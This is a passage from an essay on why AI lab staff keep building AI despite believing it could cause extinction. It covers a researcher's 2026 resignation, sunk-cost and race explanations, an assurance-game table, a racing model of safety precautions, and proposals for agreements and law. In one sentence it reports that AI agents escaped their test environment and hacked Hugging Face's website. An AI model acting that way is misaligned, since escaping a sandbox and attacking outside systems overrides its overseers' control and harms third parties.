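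In the illustrative example, someone who lived out their 40 years and was then preserved would need only a 6 per cent chance of revival, and of 1,000 further years, to match the expected years of life from building AI now. Revival would require good preservation, decades of safe storage and the eventual arrival of an aligned AI or equally advanced medicine, so the chance might well be lower than 6 per cent. But someone who builds now in the example accepts a 90 per cent chance of death, and a lab head who refused even to look into preservation would be making the kind of mistake Leake describes.

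## The employee who knows the danger: is it a mistake?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. NDTV quotes him as saying that present models pose little risk. He worries about a superintelligence that emerges once AI systems start improving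 themselves.

This is awkward for Leake, who thinks developers raise the risk because they mistakenly believe they are lowering it, and that the remedy is to explain the danger to them. Hubinger doesn't need that explanation. Fortune (2026) counts at least four times since 2023 when people more senior than Coxon had given much the same warning. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable AI, said publicly that concern generally rises with seniority. Leake hoped to gain time by convincing the heads of the labs, but if Marks is right, the people near the top need the least convincing.

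Employees who know the danger may still be mistaken about its size. "More than 10 per cent" is a long way from Leake's view that everyone dies by default, and someone whose estimate rose from 10 to 90 per cent might well resign. Staff could also be wrong about how much safer their own company is than its rivals, or about what those rivals would do if it stopped.

Coxon diagnoses the two companies differently. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He says people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race" because they trust nobody else to act responsibly.

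Leake's theory fits the first group fairly well. One OpenAI employee has written on a forum that dangerous superintelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity, but that the chance of its killing or disempowering people in the next few decades is tiny. This employee feels good about speeding up AI. The disagreement is about facts, and a better argument could settle it either way. The theory is harder to apply to the Anthropic staff whom Coxon describes.

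### Sunk costs and money

Some time after April 2024, Leake offered a "vague best guess" about why people keep working at the labs. Leake thinks a clear-headed person who had put nothing into AI yet would see that the work might make them rich for a while but would raise their own risk of dying soon by too much to be worth it. People already in the field, Leake suggests, find it easy to justify the work after the fact, or they enjoy the money and don't think about it.

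This is still a mistake theory, but explanation is a poor way to correct this kind of mistake. Someone who reasons backwards from a salary to a belief can reason the same way about the next argument they hear. The theory is also hard to check from outside, because employees with good reasons and employees with excuses would say much the same things.

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, so money didn't keep him there. But we can't learn much from one resignation about the people who stayed. People who join a lab already knowing the danger are a better test, since they have no sunk costs there. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had written at length about the risk from AI, joined Anthropic because it might be the best place to help the arrival of advanced AI go well, in particular by helping to design the character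 of its model, Claude, though he isn't confident that it is. In another comment restating the QACI plan, Leake gives Carlsmith as an example of the "competent honourable human" whose judgement the plan would rely on. Carlsmith could be wrong about Anthropic, but Leake would have trouble attributing his decision to muddled thinking.

Leake also overstates what a clear-headed employee would conclude. Suppose an employee has 40 years left to live and their work adds one in a million to the risk of extinction. Forty years is about 21 million minutes, so the work shortens their expected life by about 21 minutes. Even if they were otherwise certain to live another 1,000 years, they would lose less than nine hours. Yet the same added risk amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths worldwide.

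An employee who cares only about their own survival could accept everything Leake says about the danger and still have almost no reason to quit. To lose one of the 40 years, they would have to raise the risk of extinction by 2.5 percentage points, which hardly anyone below the leadership of a lab could do. Someone who stays for the money on these terms isn't mistaken about their interests, which diverge from the public's, as a conflict theorist would expect. An employee who gives moral weight to the 8,000 deaths and stays anyway must believe that the work makes catastrophe less likely.

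### Why outsiders don't believe it

Leake illustrates the public's disbelief with fiction, where the head of a big organisation is sometimes good, more often evil, and almost never a fool about to kill everyone, themselves included. The response to Coxon partly supports this. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke describes readers who took the post for a campaign for regulation, self-promotion, or a way to push up AI share prices. All three explanations rely on an ordinary selfish motive. Goedecke replies that people in the field have been writing the same thing for about two decades, since long before it could have helped a share price.

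Leake attributes the disbelief to a failure to imagine foolish companies. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* gives a simpler explanation, that chief executives talk about the risk but keep building AI. A listener who judges people by their conduct will discount such a warning without any theory of how companies behave. Amodei, in remarks that Willison (2026) reproduces, blames decades of distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry.

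The disbelief may be weakening. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reported that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini also thought that Coxon's decision to give up his shares protected him from the charge of profiting from the company he criticised.

### The argument from the race

When Leake called OpenAI evil, several readers offered a different explanation. One wrote that OpenAI was merely "defecting on an epistemic prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither betrayed. Another reader argued that releasing a product can be right if someone less careful would soon release a similar one, but didn't think this excused OpenAI.

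A third suggested that many people want AGI quickly because it might save them and their families from dying, which is selfish but not irrational. The reply was that even a purely selfish person could reasonably want AI stopped, and that humanity carries on developing it mainly because of "coordination problems". In a coordination problem, everyone would be better off acting together, but nobody gains by acting alone.

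The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also calls Anthropic's position a trap, not hypocrisy. Everyone involved seems to believe in the danger, but each thinks that stopping alone would give the lead to whoever worries least. Goedecke describes another belief that makes stopping harder. Many researchers expect the first AI that can improve itself to pull so far ahead that nobody catches up, and then to shut down every other project, which would make a safe AI that came second useless.

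### Two labs that would both rather stop

This could happen without greed. In a second illustrative example, two labs are close to building superintelligence. Each thinks the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent if it builds first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both stop until they know more. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, so each expects a risk of 45 per cent.

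| Risk of catastrophe, as each lab sees it | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| This lab races | 45% | 30% |
| This lab stops | 60% | 10% |

Each lab is safer doing what its rival does, whether that is racing or stopping. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma in that a lab that trusts its rival to stop has no wish to cheat. The labs can settle into racing or into stopping, and both prefer stopping.

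If q is the chance that the rival stops, racing carries a risk of 45 − 15q per cent and stopping a risk of 60 − 50q per cent. Stopping is safer once q is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. A lab that thinks its rival has a one-in-three chance of stopping will therefore race, even though its leaders want nothing from winning and would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else. Labs that share everyone's fate may have no motive to win for gain, but each still needs assurance that the other will stop.

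Private gain would make matters worse. If a lab head valued a good future shaped by their own lab at more than about 29 per cent above any other good future, they would race even against a rival that was certain to stop, because a 70 per cent chance of the future they preferred would be worth more to them than a 90 per cent chance of another good one. If both lab heads felt this way, they would be in a true prisoner's dilemma, and trusting each other to stop wouldn't help.

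At least one lab in the table is also mistaken, because each thinks the other's AI would be twice as dangerous as its own. If evidence persuaded each lab to raise its estimate of its own risk from 30 to 50 per cent, it would still race against a rival that was sure to race, but the trust each needs in the other before stopping would fall from 43 per cent to about 11. If they came to see no difference between themselves, neither would lose anything by stopping first. So people who already know the danger may still have something to learn, though more about their own company than about AI.

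Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, asks what difference it makes whether Anthropic's AI or OpenAI's kills you. An Anthropic employee can answer that the companies differ in how likely they are to kill anyone. That is fair, but it needs evidence, and every lab has an incentive to think well of its own precautions.

### What enmity adds

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a similar race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins, and the winner's level of care is the chance that its AI is safe. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, they all settle on this level of care, up to a maximum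 of 1:

s = μ / (n × e)

Here n is the number of teams and μ is the range of their skill levels. When μ is 1 and enmity is complete, two teams each take half the possible care, and five teams each take a fifth. With no enmity, every team takes full care.

Zero enmity is close to a numerical version of Leake's shared-fate claim, since a lab then values a good outcome equally whoever produces it. In this model, zero enmity makes the race safe, as Leake wants. Any team can make its AI safe by going slowly enough, and each correctly predicts how careful the others will be. The two-lab example has a different result because each lab thinks the other would be dangerous however good its intentions. Goodwill therefore makes the race safe only if developers also trust one another's competence.

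Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more information can increase the danger. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting corners might win the race. Labs that want an agreement should therefore look for ways to confirm that a rival has stopped, and be more careful about revealing who was ahead.

### Quitting, stigma and law

One alternative to explaining is to ask employees to quit. *Do you work at an AI lab?* does this and supplies a resignation letter. Someone who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 50 per cent objected that an employee's replacement would probably be almost as good at research and care far less about the danger. If the replacement did nine-tenths as much harm as the employee in the first example, quitting would save 800 expected lives instead of 8,000. That is still a lot, but the employee would also give up any influence they had inside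 the lab.

The discussion then turned to strikes and unions. A company can easily replace one researcher, but dismissing a group of them for demanding safety would make news. One commenter worried that a union would put salaries ahead of extinction. Collective action would solve part of the problem within a company, because no one would have to act alone. The company would still have to worry about its rivals.

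The appeal also assures readers they are smart enough to see through the labs' "self-deceit". Another commenter replied that people seldom welcome being told they secretly agree and are lying to themselves, and compared it to a Christian and an atheist each insisting that the other already knows the truth. The same objection applies to Leake's account of sunk costs, which could be true of many employees and still be useless to say to any of them.

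Coxon made a milder request, asking fellow researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of putting their heads down. Forlini complained that Coxon gave no specific evidence of wrongdoing and didn't say what anyone should do. The first complaint is fair, but the second is less so, because Coxon said agreements between American labs on the pace of development had become more feasible after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also said preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

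Some critics want moral stigma. They argue that people judge other people more readily than they judge abstract risks, and that the public won't believe a company is endangering every child while the company's critics stay friends with its staff. Anyone who left and spoke out could earn forgiveness. Unlike explanation, stigma can reach the selfish employee who doesn't mind losing 21 minutes. But it could also drive away people who would have listened. An alignment researcher at OpenAI objected to comparisons with the Nazis, saying that such comparisons gave no motive to talk to the people making them. Another participant preferred to call the work evil but not the worker, to leave room for a gradual change of mind.

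*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* warns that activists attract attention with dramatic stories about enemies, for instance by telling one leader that another wants to destroy them. By the formula above, campaigners who made the labs hate one another would raise e, and each lab would take less care. Public disapproval of all the labs equally needn't have this effect.

Agreements deal with the race directly. Two labs in an assurance game could rely on a promise and a way to check it, since neither would want to cheat. This would be harder with more labs. Suppose a lab has five rivals instead of one and still wants a 43 per cent chance that all of them stop. If the rivals decide independently, each must be about 84 per cent likely to stop. A law binding all the labs could provide that assurance at once, and would also restrain a lab head who wanted to win for private reasons.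 *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* calls for a legal limit on AGI capabilities, set conservatively because nobody knows how far it is safe to go.

Such a law would need public support, so the danger would have to be explained to the public. Samin thinks that if all 8 billion people knew what many LessWrong users know, the labs couldn't go on as they are and AGI wouldn't arrive for some time. Leake has been much warier of alarming the public, for fear of drawing more people into the race.

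### Anthropic's case for staying in front

Coxon's charge applies most strongly to Anthropic, which he had joined partly because it had a reputation for taking safety more seriously than OpenAI. CTech reports that after some months there, he concluded that no company could currently be trusted to build AI that outperforms people at a broad range of tasks. The Next Web contrasts Amodei's warning in January 2026 of a serious challenge to civilisation with the company's decision in February to abandon a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself.

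The case for Anthropic is the race argument. If careful developers hold back while others continue, the careful ones lose influence and the danger remains. According to Samin, dozens of people work on making Anthropic's models more capable because they think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on the benefits of its being at the frontier, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

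In the two-lab example, this case is sound provided that Anthropic is safer than its rivals and they are unlikely to stop. Coxon's charge that neither company acts responsibly challenges the claim that Anthropic is safer. If the charge persuaded Anthropic's staff that their company was no safer than the rest, they would lose their main reason for racing. But if it only drove the most worried of them to resign, Anthropic might lose its safety advantage without any rival slowing down.

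The decision to drop the unilateral commitment affects the second condition. In the example, a promise to stop regardless of what rivals do raises the risk from 45 to 60 per cent if the rival races. But abandoning it gives rivals less reason to expect restraint, and so more reason to race themselves. In *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the non-profit Center for AI Safety describes a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, which loosens commitments further. A public promise to stop if rivals verifiably stop too would avoid much of the added risk of a unilateral promise and still give rivals some assurance.

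Coxon wrote that rushing to solve alignment "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". Someone who stays at Anthropic because its rivals won't stop therefore needs good evidence about those rivals, including how they would respond to a serious offer to stop together. Axios reports that the companies "practically beg for regulation or a global pause" while going ahead at full speed. Such pleas are easy to make, and a rival can't tell from them alone whether the company making them would keep an agreement.
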